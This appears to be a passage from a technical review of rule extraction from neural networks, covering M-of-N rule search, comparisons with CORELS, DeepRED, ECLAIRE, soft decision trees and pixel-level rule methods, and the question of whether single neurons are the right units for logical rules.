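M-of-N rules need propositions that are true or false, so the method first uses information gain to choose a split for every neuron. Information gain measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about another variable. The uncertainty of a group of examples is its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the group that belongs to class i. Entropy is 0 bits for a group from a single class and 1 bit for a group divided equally between two classes.

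Suppose a network assigns four images to class A and four to class B. A hidden neuron has activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 for the A images and 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the B images. A split at 0.65 puts three A images above it and leaves one A image and four B images below. The upper group has an entropy of 0 bits and the lower group 0.72. The split therefore reduces the average entropy, weighted by group size, from 1 bit to 0.45, a gain of 0.55. A split at 0.5 gains only 0.19 bits, because it also puts one B image in the upper group.

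For the neuron it is explaining, the method picks the split with the highest information gain about the network's final answer. For each of that neuron's inputs, it then picks the split with the highest information gain about whether the neuron is above its own split. Inputs with negative weights become negated literals. A filter in a convolutional layer has a separate neuron for every position in the image, and the method explains only the neuron whose split gives the most information about the answer.

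The method then searches through M-of-N rules in weight order, starting from the inputs with the largest weights. No candidate depends on the result of another, so many processors can test them in parallel. The method returns the rule with the lowest value of

E + βC

where E is the error, meaning the share of test inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree, and C is the complexity of the rule. The researcher chooses β. At 0, only accuracy counts, and higher values favour shorter rules.

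A rule's complexity is the logarithm of its length in disjunctive normal form (DNF), divided by the logarithm of the greatest DNF length an M-of-N rule could have with the same inputs. The DNF length of an M-of-N rule is M times the number of ways to choose M literals from N.

Odense gives an example from a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. Each neuron in the first layer receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so it has 25 inputs. For one of these neurons, the most accurate rule was 3-of-6. There are 20 ways to choose three literals from six, which gives a length of 3 × 20 = 60. The longest possible rule, 13-of-25, has 5,200,300 conjunctions, which gives a length of 13 × 5,200,300 = 67,603,900. The complexity of the 3-of-6 rule is therefore log 60 / log 67,603,900, or 4.09/18.03 = 0.227.

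With higher values of β, the search returned three shorter rules for the same neuron:

| Rule | Length in DNF | Complexity | Error | Best of the four if β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 60 | 0.227 | 0.061 | below 0.18 |
| 2-of-4 | 12 | 0.138 | 0.077 | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| 2-of-3 | 6 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.59 to 2.3 |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.330 | above 2.3 |

If β is 0.5, for instance, the 2-of-4 rule scores 0.077 + 0.5 × 0.138 = 0.146, while 3-of-6 scores 0.175 and 2-of-3 scores 0.150.

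The 3-of-6 rule uses only six of the 25 pixels but matches the neuron on 93.9 percent of patches. In one patch, four of the six literals were true, so the rule predicted an activation above the neuron's split of 0.134. The actual activation was 0.474.

The complexity values are relative to the number of inputs. A 3-of-6 rule has a complexity of 0.227 for a neuron with 25 inputs but about 0.045 for one with 128. Low complexity also does not guarantee that a person will understand the rule. Odense acknowledges that understanding depends on the reader and has to be tested for each use.

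### A comparison with provably optimal rules

The search can miss the best description of a neuron if that description is not an M-of-N rule, as with the neuron that computes "x₁, or x₂ and x₃", or if it leaves out some of the inputs with the largest weights. To see how much accuracy this loses, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search with CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list for a given penalty on complexity. A rule list has the form "if A, then true; otherwise, if B, then false; otherwise, true". CORELS can prove that its list is the best because it calculates limits on how good the untested lists could be and rules out those that could not be better.

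The network for the car evaluation data has two hidden layers, and the network that predicts where proteins are located in *E. coli* bacteria has one. Each row of the table compares rules of similar complexity, which is given in brackets.

| Layer | Accuracy of CORELS | Accuracy of M-of-N search |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first layer | 93.4% (0.124) | 90.3% (0.131) |
| Cars, first layer | 87.3% (0.040) | 85.4% (0.031) |
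| Cars, second layer | 99.1% (0.053) | 98.4% (0.057) |
| Cars, second layer | 99.4% (0.079) | 98.6% (0.069) |
| *E. coli* | 91.6% (0.165) | 89.4% (0.132) |
| *E. coli* | 92.6% (0.287) | 90.2% (0.189) |

The M-of-N rules are about 0.7 to 3 points less accurate, but in the *E. coli* rows they are simpler. One CORELS run on the cars took 1,800 seconds, while the M-of-N search took one second. On a network for the promoter problem, CORELS ran out of memory, and the M-of-N search found rules with 89 percent accuracy in 700 seconds.

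On small networks, then, M-of-N rules in weight order do nearly as well as rules chosen from a much wider set. CORELS would be too slow to run the same check on the image networks. The comparison also does not test the choice of splits, because someone has to choose them before running CORELS.

### Results by layer

The main experiment used three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each has two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 filters, a third layer of 128 neurons that output their weighted totals unchanged, and a softmax layer with ten outputs. The first network uses rectified linear neurons in its convolutional layers, and the second uses the hyperbolic tangent. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained both end to end, adjusting all the layers together by backpropagation. The third network also uses rectified linear neurons, but they trained its first three layers as an autoencoder,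 without labels, and then trained the softmax layer separately.

In the two end-to-end networks, the hidden layers did not have rules that were both short and accurate. Some error remained even when β was 0, which let the search use rules of any length. The lowest error in each layer was about the same in both networks, but the rules for the hyperbolic tangent network could be made much shorter before the error rose. In its second layer, the error was 6.6 percent at a complexity of 0.18 and 8.4 percent at 0.048. Each neuron in that layer has 144 inputs, so these complexities correspond roughly to an 11-of-26 rule and a 3-of-8 rule.

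Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that the hyperbolic tangent helps because it levels off at both ends, which may leave fewer inputs that matter only slightly. This would fit the work of González and colleagues, who pushed activations towards the ends of the same curve.

The third layer was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because it has many inputs that are too weak individually to include in a rule but together significantly affect the neuron. The poor results support Frosst and Hinton's argument about weak regularities, though the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

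Depth alone does not determine how hard a layer is to describe. In the car network, the rules for the second layer were much more accurate than those for the first, but in the end-to-end digit networks, the third layer was harder to describe than the two below it.

With β at 0.1, by contrast, the softmax layer of the end-to-end networks had rules for digits that were 98.7 percent accurate at an average complexity of 0.06. For a neuron with 128 inputs, that is about the complexity of a 3-of-9 or 4-of-8 rule. The article's text gives this layer's error as "0.013%", but the accuracy in its table shows that the error is 1.3 percent.

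The autoencoder-trained network showed the reverse pattern, with hidden layers that were generally easier to describe. In the third layer, the error rose significantly only when the average complexity fell below 0.08. But the search found no accurate rules of any length for the softmax layer. The article's abstract lists autoencoders among the networks whose softmax layer is easy to explain, which contradicts both the article's results section and Odense's thesis.

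One possible reason is that end-to-end training teaches the last hidden layer to tell the classes apart, so a few of its neurons can be enough to identify a digit. An autoencoder's hidden layers only have to preserve information about the image, so the softmax layer may need to combine many of their neurons. Odense leaves the cause open but concludes that the last layer is readable mainly because of the learning algorithm. A DBN's hidden layers also learn without labels before fine-tuning. If they behave like the autoencoder's, short rules may fail in the output layer of a DBN that has not been fine-tuned, though nobody ran this search on one.

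### How far the negative result reaches

The experiments tested only one kind of rule, so they support a narrower claim than the general impossibility that Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggested.

Each neuron had only one split, and Odense expects that several would make the rules more accurate but longer. Each literal referred to a single neuron. When Odense tried combinations of neurons called principal components instead, the results for the last layers changed completely, so the choice of propositions matters. The networks were small, with at most four layers, and they classified small images or short tables of data. Odense did not test larger networks, which might be harder to describe.

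Whether a rule is good enough also depends on its purpose. A rule of about 3-of-8 that is wrong in 8.4 percent of cases gives a fair idea of when a neuron is active, but it would be a poor basis for certifying a medical device.

### How good the rules for the last layer are

Odense extracted rules from the last layer of five more networks that had learned from labels in the usual way.

| Data | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
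|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| Digits | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Clothing | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Cars | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.18 | 0 |
| Promoters | 99.1% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| *E. coli* | 96.8% | 96.5% | 0.145 | 0.06 |

For digits, accepting a 0.9-point loss in accuracy shortens a typical rule's DNF from about 10²⁷ literals to just over 200. The last layer evidently needs only a few of its inputs to get most answers right.

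These accuracies look better than they are, however, because each rule covers only one output. A rule that always outputs "not a seven" is right about 90 percent of the time on the ten digits, and one that always outputs "not this person" is right about 97.5 percent of the time on the 40 people in the face data. It is more informative to compare each extracted rule's error with that of such a constant rule. For digits, the error falls from about 10 percent to 1.3 percent, a reduction of 87 percent.

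The first-layer neuron from the clothing network looks better by the same calculation. Its single-literal rule had an error of 33 percent. A constant rule is just as simple, and the search would have returned one if its error had been lower, so a constant rule's error must be at least 33 percent. The 3-of-6 rule therefore removed at least 81 percent of a constant rule's error. By this measure, the neuron is described almost as well as the digit outputs, but it was the filter's most informative neuron, and others may be described less well.

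Errors of 1.3 percent can also add up across the ten outputs. If they all fell on different images, at least one rule would be wrong on 13 percent of images.

The rules nearly always agree with the network on ordinary images, but they can differ on images altered to fool it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez generated 1,000 such images of digits, each with small changes, and the network got every one wrong. With rules in place of its last layer, it classified 376 correctly. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 37.6 percent of these images. Odense suggests that the many inputs that hardly matter for ordinary images can outweigh the important ones if an attacker pushes them all in the same direction. The rules leave those inputs out, so someone who relied on the rules would not see this weakness in the network.

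### Rules for the last layer and pictures for its neurons

A rule for the last layer refers to hidden neurons, so it explains little until the reader knows what those neurons respond to. Odense proposes a modular explanation, which uses rules to explain the last layer and pictures to explain the neurons in those rules. Similarly, a driver explaining why they stopped at a junction might mention the stop sign without being expected to say how they recognised it.

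Odense tried this on the network for faces. The rule for person 32 uses five of the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer and agrees with the network on every image:

- The face is person 32 if at least three of these are true: H₇₁, H₁₅₄, not H₂₂₈, not H₂₃₈, not H₂₄₆.

To illustrate the literals, Odense used LIME, a method that explains a model's answer for a single input. LIME divides a photograph into segments, replaces random segments with their average brightness, and records how the answer changes. It then fits a linear model to find which segments most influence the answer. Odense applied LIME to each literal separately by building a copy of the network whose only output shows whether that literal is true.

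In one photograph of person 32, all five literals were true, and Odense illustrated three of them. The right cheek mattered for two of the three and the chin for only one. The rule fails only if at least three of the five literals become false. Changing the cheek could therefore change the answer if it also affected one of the two remaining literals, while changing the chin probably would not. LIME alone ranks the segments but does not show how they combine in this way.

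The rule also helps to explain why a photograph is not of person 32. A 3-of-5 rule fails exactly when at least three of its literals are false, so the same method can illustrate those false literals. In one such photograph, the important regions included the mouth and nose.

The pictures are much less precise than the rule. LIME marked the area above the right eye as important for the network's answer, but not for any of the three illustrated literals. This may be due to LIME's settings, or the area may matter for the two literals that Odense did not illustrate. The important regions for a single neuron also varied between photographs.

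Odense therefore also generated images that activate each neuron as strongly as possible. They show faint outlines of faces, with important regions all over the image, and Odense found them too vague to analyse precisely. The shoulders were important for every literal in the rule, so the network may recognise this person partly by clothing or posture. Odense calls the experiments a proof of concept, and nobody tested whether the pictures helped people predict the network's answers.

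### Logic programs about filters

Other systems divide the work in a similar way for larger convolutional networks. They write rules about the filters in the last convolutional layer and use pictures or labels to explain what each filter detects, so they don't need rules for the hidden layers below.

The ERIC method of Townsend and colleagues produced between 25 and 36 rules for each combination of three road types, with about five conditions per rule. The best set of rules used at most 33 of the layer's 512 filters and classified 90.3 percent of test images correctly, compared with 94.7 percent for the network, so its fidelity must be between 85.0 and 95.6 percent. Rules from lower layers were generally worse, but those from the tenth layer were unusually good, possibly because the network condenses that layer's output by pooling, as it does for the thirteenth and last layer.

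To label the filters, Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training images that activated each one most strongly. One filter responded to crowds, another to cars, and another to patches of grass in deserts. With these labels, one rule becomes "if there is a crowd and no grass, then street". This would be a bad rule in general, but it makes sense for a network trained only on images of streets, forest roads and desert roads.

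The rules also reproduced some of the network's mistakes. In one example, they classified a forest road with few trees and some grass at the side as a desert road, because one rule assigns scenes with grass and no trees to that class. Such a rule could help someone find what is wrong with the network. But Townsend and colleagues show only three such examples, so it is unclear how often the rules explain a mistake.

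The labels are a weak point. Each filter's label comes from only the ten images that produce its strongest responses, but the filter counts as active whenever its response is above average, which may happen for a large share of the images. The "crowd" filter may therefore be active in many scenes without a crowd. Some filters were also hard to label. One was labelled "grey", and another "TreesMisc" because its images had no obvious feature in common.

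NeSyFOLD, a later system, labels filters automatically. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the system runs all the training images through a network such as VGG16 and learns a logic program with exceptions from the last layer's filters. A typical rule is that a room is a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow, unless it also contains a sink. NeSyFOLD can give the same filter several labels. The labelling requires images in which someone has already marked the objects, and most data sets do not include these marks.

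Bologna and Fossati (2020), in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, use more rules in place of labels. They first extract rules that predict the class from the filters' responses, using the staircase activations of the DIMLP. For each rule, they build a small network from the original convolutional layers, without training a new classifier, to decide whether an image satisfies the rule. They then extract rules about pixels from this network. This breaks one hard problem into many smaller ones that can be solved in parallel. According to Townsend and colleagues, however, only the rules about filters are used to classify images, while the rules about pixels serve as explanations.

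### From digits to photographs

Rules about pixels or small parts of an image can become very numerous when the images are more varied. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, measured this with a method that needs no labels for filters or objects. A small network first estimates how likely each patch of 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 pixels is to belong to each class. A second network, based on VGG16, classifies the whole image from these probabilities and the original pixels. The extracted rules can refer to both.

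One rule for the digit nine requires three patches around the loop to look like part of a nine and a patch near the bottom not to look like part of an eight. Without the last condition, an eight could also satisfy the rule.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Happy or other faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 99.6% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Number of rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
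| Training images covered per rule | 473 | 6 | 23 |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2.1% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
| Fidelity | 99.1% | 76.6% | 91.5% |
| Fidelity on covered images | 99.0% | 69.0% | 89.9% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Boutay and colleagues count an image that no rule covers as agreement with the network, which raises the reported fidelity for the photographs. On the images that at least one rule covers, the rules agree with the network only 69 percent of the time.

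Individual rules are short in all three tasks, but there are about twelve times as many for photographs as for digits. Digits are usually centred and similar in size, while a cat or truck can appear at any angle, distance or position. Many rules for photographs therefore apply to only a few images. One rule for trucks covers seven training images and one test image, whereas one rule for zeros covers 3,362 training images.

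The figures come from a single run for each task, because extraction alone took about 52 hours on 48 processors for the photographs. Some of the growth is due to the method, which requires the rules to match the network's answer on every training image. Townsend and colleagues needed at most 36 rules for photographs of roads, but they had only three classes, accepted errors on the training images, and wrote their rules about filters that had already learned to recognise things like crowds and trees.

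## Whether using the hidden layers gives better rules than ignoring them

Pedagogical methods try to learn rules from a network's inputs and outputs alone, so they work the same way whether the network has one hidden layer or a hundred. They can ignore the hidden neurons because the rules they look for are about inputs such as pixels or blood tests. Decompositional methods, which use the hidden layers, take longer and sometimes never finish, as DeepRED's failures show, so they are worth using only if the hidden layers lead to better rules.

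Nearly half of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed are pedagogical, but this count doesn't show which family gives better rules. Only 27 of the methods came with software that others could run, which makes direct comparisons difficult.

### DeepRED against a single decision tree

Zilke and colleagues compared DeepRED with a simple pedagogical method. They trained C4.5, the tree learner DeepRED also uses, on the same examples with the network's predictions as labels.

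Zilke and colleagues' two artificial problems gave opposite results. Problem I includes the comparison x₃ > x₄ > x₅, which trees express badly. DeepRED's best rules for it were much shorter than the tree's and more faithful to the network. Problem II has the condition x₅ > 0.8, which a tree can express in a single test, and the tree's rules were shorter and much more faithful. They had expected trees to do well on such a problem, but they could not explain why using the hidden layers seemed to make DeepRED's results worse.

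The result for problem I is weaker evidence for using the hidden layers than it looks. DeepRED did best with pruned inputs, and its four-rule description came from a network without x₄ and x₅, so a comparison of x₃, x₄ and x₅ in the hidden layers cannot explain the quality of those rules. The competing tree was built without this pruning, although the pruning technique treats the network as a black box and would have suited a pedagogical method just as well.

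Parity gave a much clearer result. Both methods used 150 of the 256 possible patterns of eight inputs (59 percent). DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly, including on the remaining patterns. The tree never did better than guessing on new patterns. DeepRED still found sensible rules with only half of the training patterns (29 percent of the total).

The tree fails because each correct rule for parity covers a single pattern and gives no information about the others. DeepRED can learn the separate steps of the network's calculation, as an example from Zilke and colleagues with four inputs shows. Suppose the network first determines whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, then does the same for x₃ and x₄, and finally checks whether exactly one of these two results is true. Four examples are then enough:

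| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Exactly one of x₁, x₂ | Exactly one of x₃, x₄ | Odd number of true inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | no | no | no |
| 1101 | no | yes | yes |
| 1000 | yes | no | yes |
| 0110 | yes | yes | no |

The examples contain every combination of x₁ and x₂, every combination of x₃ and x₄, and every combination of the two intermediate results. DeepRED reads the intermediate results from the hidden neurons, so it can learn all three steps completely and combine them into rules for all 16 patterns. A tree trained only on the inputs and the final answers has no evidence about the 12 patterns missing from the examples.

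However, Zilke and colleagues built the parity network by hand so that each neuron computed one small step. Networks trained on examples seldom split a computation into such simple steps. When González and colleagues used trained networks, they had to prune connections before their rules beat C4.5's, and even pruning did not help with parity.

### ECLAIRE against the same kind of baseline

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a pedagogical baseline on networks trained by backpropagation. The baseline uses C5.0 to learn rules that predict a network's answers directly from the inputs.

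| Task | Baseline fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | Baseline rules | ECLAIRE rules | Baseline seconds | ECLAIRE seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | 53.0% | 91.4% | 1 | 87 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Oestrogen receptors | 93.0% | 94.7% | 22 | 48 | 21 | 61 |
| Tumour type | 89.3% | 89.4% | 13 | 30 | 17 | 54 |
| Gamma rays | 85.4% | 87.4% | 58 | 396 | 3 | 58 |
| Neutrinos | 94.1% | 94.6% | 151 | 1,485 | 87 | 2,931 |
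| 26 letters | 60.3% | 55.7% | 468 | 1,219 | 5 | 473 |

ECLAIRE has a large advantage only on exclusive or, where two of the ten inputs matter. Knowing just one of them doesn't help, because half of the examples belong to each class whether that input is high or low. C5.0 chooses one condition at a time, so it found no useful first condition and gave every example the same default answer.

The hidden layers can turn this into an easier problem. Suppose a hidden neuron responds to "x₁ is high and x₂ is low". C5.0 can learn to predict the answer from the neuron, and then to predict from the inputs whether the neuron is active. The second task is easy because x₁ is informative by itself. The neuron's condition holds for 25 percent of all examples, but for 50 percent of those in which x₁ is high.

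On the four real tasks with two classes, ECLAIRE's fidelity is 0.1 to 2 percentage points higher than the baseline's, but it needs two to ten times as many rules and takes about 3 to 34 times as long. On the letters task, it is worse than the baseline on every measure in the table. REM-D, which merges rules layer by layer, has lower fidelity than the baseline on four of the five real tasks and almost the same fidelity on the fifth, tumour type.

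ECLAIRE's rules have one benefit that fidelity does not show. On tumour type, where the classes are very unequal, their AUC was 77.4 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the baseline's rules.

Some of ECLAIRE's advantage may also come from voting. It combines the sets of rules extracted from each hidden layer, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this to a random forest, in which many trees trained on different samples correct each other's errors. Several pedagogical trees could also vote, but the comparison included only one set of rules from the baseline. A variant of ECLAIRE that also uses the inputs as a layer reached 64.7 percent on the letters, more than either method in the table. Combining different views of the data evidently helps, but measuring how much the hidden layers contribute would require a voting baseline.

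### Better questions for a black box

Both baselines learned only from the examples they had, but a pedagogical method can also run the network on new inputs. TREPAN does this at every node of its tree. REFNE, one of five methods tested in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, picks a random value for each input and adds the resulting examples, with the network's outputs, to the training data. For the eight-input parity network, a program could run all 256 patterns instantly, which would remove the tree's disadvantage.

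*Towards a theory of model distillation* identifies a class of functions for which such questions are enough. Suppose the network's answer depends on only k of its d true-or-false inputs. Most theorists believe that learning such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of dᵏ steps, which is 10¹⁵ for five relevant inputs out of 1,000.

Querying the network takes far less computation. A program can take two inputs that produce different outputs and, in one of them, change half of the features that differ to match the other. The network's new output shows which half contains a feature that matters. With 1,000 features, repeating this finds one that matters in about ten queries. After finding all five, the program needs only the outputs for their 32 combinations. It also has to try random inputs to find pairs with different outputs, but the total number of queries remains small. The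 method does not depend on the network's architecture.

Exclusive or with ten inputs belongs to this class, with k = 2, so ECLAIRE's 38-point lead shows a weakness of learning one condition at a time from a fixed set of examples. Other pedagogical methods could solve the problem.

The hidden layers become more useful when the answer depends on many inputs. Turning a network into an equivalent small decision tree is NP-hard in general, even with unlimited queries to the network. *Towards a theory of model distillation* gives an algorithm that avoids this difficulty for networks that linearly encode the steps of the tree. The algorithm takes a candidate conjunction, such as "x₃ and not x₈", and tests whether some weighted sum of the network's activations reproduces its truth value. If so, the conjunction may be a path in the tree. In experiments, the algorithm recovered trees from deep networks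 that had learned to compute a decision tree. This is a good theoretical reason to use the hidden layers, but only for networks whose behaviour a small tree can describe.

### Soft decision trees

Instead of looking for better rules in the hidden layers, Frosst and Hinton made the tree itself more flexible. An ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold at each node. In their soft decision tree, a node gives every input a weight and calculates the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

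p = σ(β(x·w + b))

Here x·w is the weighted sum of the inputs, b is a bias, and β determines how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that is the same for every image. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the first node sends an image right with probability 0.9 and the next sends it left to a leaf with probability 0.8, the probability of reaching that leaf is 0.72. The tree takes its answer from the most probable leaf, so a reader has only one path to follow.

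The designer chooses the tree's depth, and gradient descent adjusts all nodes and leaves together. A penalty encourages each node to use both branches about equally, because without it some nodes got stuck sending nearly every example down the same branch. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's class probabilities, which carry more information than a label. If the network gives an image a 90 percent chance of being a 3 and a 9 percent chance of being an 8, the tree can learn that the two digits look similar.

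On handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21 percent of test images correctly. A soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45 percent when trained on the labels alone and 96.76 percent when also trained to match the network, so this distillation closed about half of the gap. On a data set of letters, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 percent, while the ensemble of networks used to train it reached 95.9 percent.

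These accuracies imply that the distilled tree for digits agrees with its network on about 96 to 97.6 percent of test images. The rules that Tran and d'Avila Garcez read from the weights of 155 DBNs had an average fidelity of at most 84.7 percent. The networks differed, and the soft tree had the advantage of learning from the true labels. Still, a method that ignored the hidden layers copied a deep network's digit classifications much better than rules stacked layer by layer did.

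The tree's explanations are not logical rules in the usual sense. A path of eight nodes uses 6,272 weights, 784 per node. Frosst and Hinton display each node's weights as a picture, which sometimes makes the decision clear. One node near the bottom only separates threes from eights, and its picture highlights the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. For the board game Connect Four, the first node distinguishes games played at the edges of the board from those played in the centre.

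### Extracting rules from DBNs without translating their weights

Some researchers have used pedagogical methods for DBNs too. In *Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Medical Examination Data* (2018), Kamada, Ichimura and Harada trained a DBN on 80,000 health-check records from Hiroshima. The network adds neurons and layers during training when its weights keep fluctuating. To extract rules, they used data from about 400 people who had had blood tests but no scans. They gave the DBN an averaged image in place of each missing scan, recorded its estimates of each person's cancer risk, and trained C4.5 to predict those estimates from the blood tests.

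Kamada and colleagues discuss how signals pass from layer to layer, but they gave C4.5 only the inputs and outputs. It produced 18 rules. In one of them, the risk of lung cancer is 35 to 50 percent if the white blood cell count, albumin and total protein are all outside the normal range.

They report an accuracy of 98.2 percent for the rules, but in the one decision tree they print, at least 363 of 401 cases belong to the same class, so always predicting that class would match more than 90 percent of them. The rules also describe how the DBN behaves without some of its usual information, because the averaged image replaced real scans.

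They did use the hidden neurons to repair the network. Their program finds neurons that activate mostly for correct answers or mostly for wrong ones and changes the connected weights. This raised accuracy for lung cancer from 95.5 to 98.1 percent. But they describe the method as correcting errors on test cases, so the improvement may not carry over to new patients.

Hayashi, in *Use of a Deep Belief Network for Small High-Level Abstraction Data Sets*, uses a DBN only to provide starting weights for an ordinary network. According to *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning*, these weights help backpropagation to reach a good solution. The rules come from an algorithm called Re-RX, whose steps appear in *Use of an artificial intelligence‐based rule extraction approach*:

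1. Train a network and prune it.
2. Keep only the inputs that are still connected and the examples that the network classifies correctly.
3. Learn rules from the inputs that are categories. Hayashi uses J48graft, a relative of C4.5, for this.
4. If a rule covers many examples but makes too many errors, repeat the procedure on those examples with the inputs that the rule does not mention.
5. When only numerical inputs are left, separate the classes with a linear boundary.

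Hayashi applied the method to three small medical data sets, on breast cancer, breast X-rays and skin diseases. The network determines which inputs and examples the rule learner receives, but no rule refers to a hidden neuron. The rules may classify patients well, but they are of little use for finding the network's mistakes, because step 2 removes every example that the network gets wrong.

### Thousands of rules about pixels

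In *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025), Bologna, Boutay and colleagues use a pedagogical method to extract rules from deep image networks. They add a fixed layer directly after the input that rounds each pixel's brightness to one of a limited number of levels. As in a DIMLP, the network's answer can then change only at known thresholds.

Their first algorithm, Fidex, explains the network's output for a single image. It starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the threshold that most improves agreement with the network on the training images the rule covers. It stops when the rule agrees with the network on all of those images or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training image, sorts the rules by how many images they cover, and keeps rules from the top of the list until they cover the whole training set.

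| Task | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Rule accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | 99.4% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 6,082 | 5.5 |
| Digits, VGG | 99.5% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 6,064 | 5.6 |
| Happy or other faces, VGG | 90.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Cracks in buildings, VGG | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

In the first two rows, the network's depth made no practical difference to the extraction, which shows the strength of the pedagogical approach. The small network has two convolutional layers and the other is based on the much deeper VGG, but fidelity and the number of rules are almost the same.

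The weakness is the number of rules. A person can read the rule that explains a particular image, but few people will read 6,000 of them. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that examining the rules takes a long time. Extraction took about 13 hours on 128 processors in one case, even though the program skipped 80 to 95 percent of the pixels and thresholds at each step to save time.

Using intermediate features might reduce the number of rules, but the evidence is mixed. Boutay and colleagues used estimates for small patches of the image. For digits, they needed less than a third as many rules and got higher fidelity. For happy faces, they needed slightly more rules and got lower fidelity. However, their networks were different, and a separate network produced the estimates.

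*Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* makes a more direct comparison, testing a decompositional method for binarised image networks against two methods that learn from the inputs alone. The rules were similarly accurate, except that the decompositional method did slightly better on the CIFAR photographs.

### The same answers for different reasons

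These experiments measure how well rules predict a network's answers. Odense questions whether we can be sure that an explanation reflects a network's reasoning if the method ignored the network's structure. High fidelity is not enough to show that it does, because different features often occur together in the data.

Suppose a bank's network refuses loans to people from one district. In the bank's records, 97 percent of applicants either live there and have a low income, or live elsewhere and have a higher one. A tree learner might then return the rule "refuse if income is low", with a fidelity of 97 percent. A bank clerk could use this rule to predict most decisions. But it would mislead a court deciding whether the bank discriminates by district, and it would become less accurate if people with low incomes moved out of the district.

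An investigator can expose the error by changing the applicant's district, leaving the income as it is, and checking whether the network's answer changes. Under the rule, it should not. Researchers could measure fidelity on many such altered inputs and report it next to the usual figure. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so its queries already include people with low incomes from every district, which would help it find the right rule.

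Using the hidden layers does not prevent the error. DeepRED and ECLAIRE learn their trees from activations recorded on the available examples. When they translate a neuron that responds to the district into conditions on the inputs, conditions on income fit almost as well as conditions on district. A method that reads the weights has an advantage because it can check whether the network uses income at all.

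Changing a network's inputs cannot always show how it calculates its answer, because two different calculations can give the same answer for every possible input. For example, one network might determine parity (whether the number of true inputs is odd or even) by comparing inputs in pairs, while another counts the true inputs. An investigator can tell them apart only by examining or changing their internal calculations.

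Suppose that, according to the extracted rules, certain neurons represent "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true". The investigator runs the network on 1000, for which this proposition is true and the answer is "odd", then runs it on 1100, for which the proposition is false, and copies the activations of those neurons from the second run into the first. If the rules are right, the later layers now receive signals that neither pair has exactly one true input, and the answer should change to "even". If it stays "odd", either the neurons do not represent the proposition or the network does not use it in the way the rules describe. Gao and colleagues made a similar change when they switched the internal signal for a quotation mark from double to single.

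This kind of test matters most to someone who wants to repair a network, since changing the wrong neurons may leave the fault in place. It only works for rules that mention intermediate steps, such as rules for separate layers and DeepRED's rules before it merges them. The merged rules mention only inputs, as pedagogical rules do, so they can't be used to predict the effect of changing a hidden neuron.

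## Whether single neurons are the right units for logical rules

Copying an intermediate result from one run to another requires knowing which neurons hold it. Nearly all the methods above assume that each neuron represents one proposition. If a network stores a concept as a pattern over many neurons, rules about single neurons can fail even when short rules about the concept exist. The poor results for some hidden layers would then come from treating single neurons as propositions, rather than from a limit of logic.

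### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, that output their weighted sums unchanged, and an input photograph can show wheels, water or fur. Wheels raise h₁ by 2 and h₂ by 1. Water lowers h₁ by 1 and raises h₂ by 1. Fur lowers h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 2. Each concept has its own direction in the plane of the two activations, and each neuron responds to all three concepts.

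| In the photograph | h₁ | h₂ | 2h₁ + h₂ (wheels) | h₂ − h₁ (water) | −h₁ − 2h₂ (fur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| Water | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Fur | −1 | −2 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Wheels and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Wheels and fur | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Water and fur | −2 | −1 | −5 | 1 | 4 |

Each weighted sum in the last three columns is above 0 exactly when its concept is present. If the propositions are about these sums, every concept has a rule with a single literal, such as "water if h₂ − h₁ is above 0".

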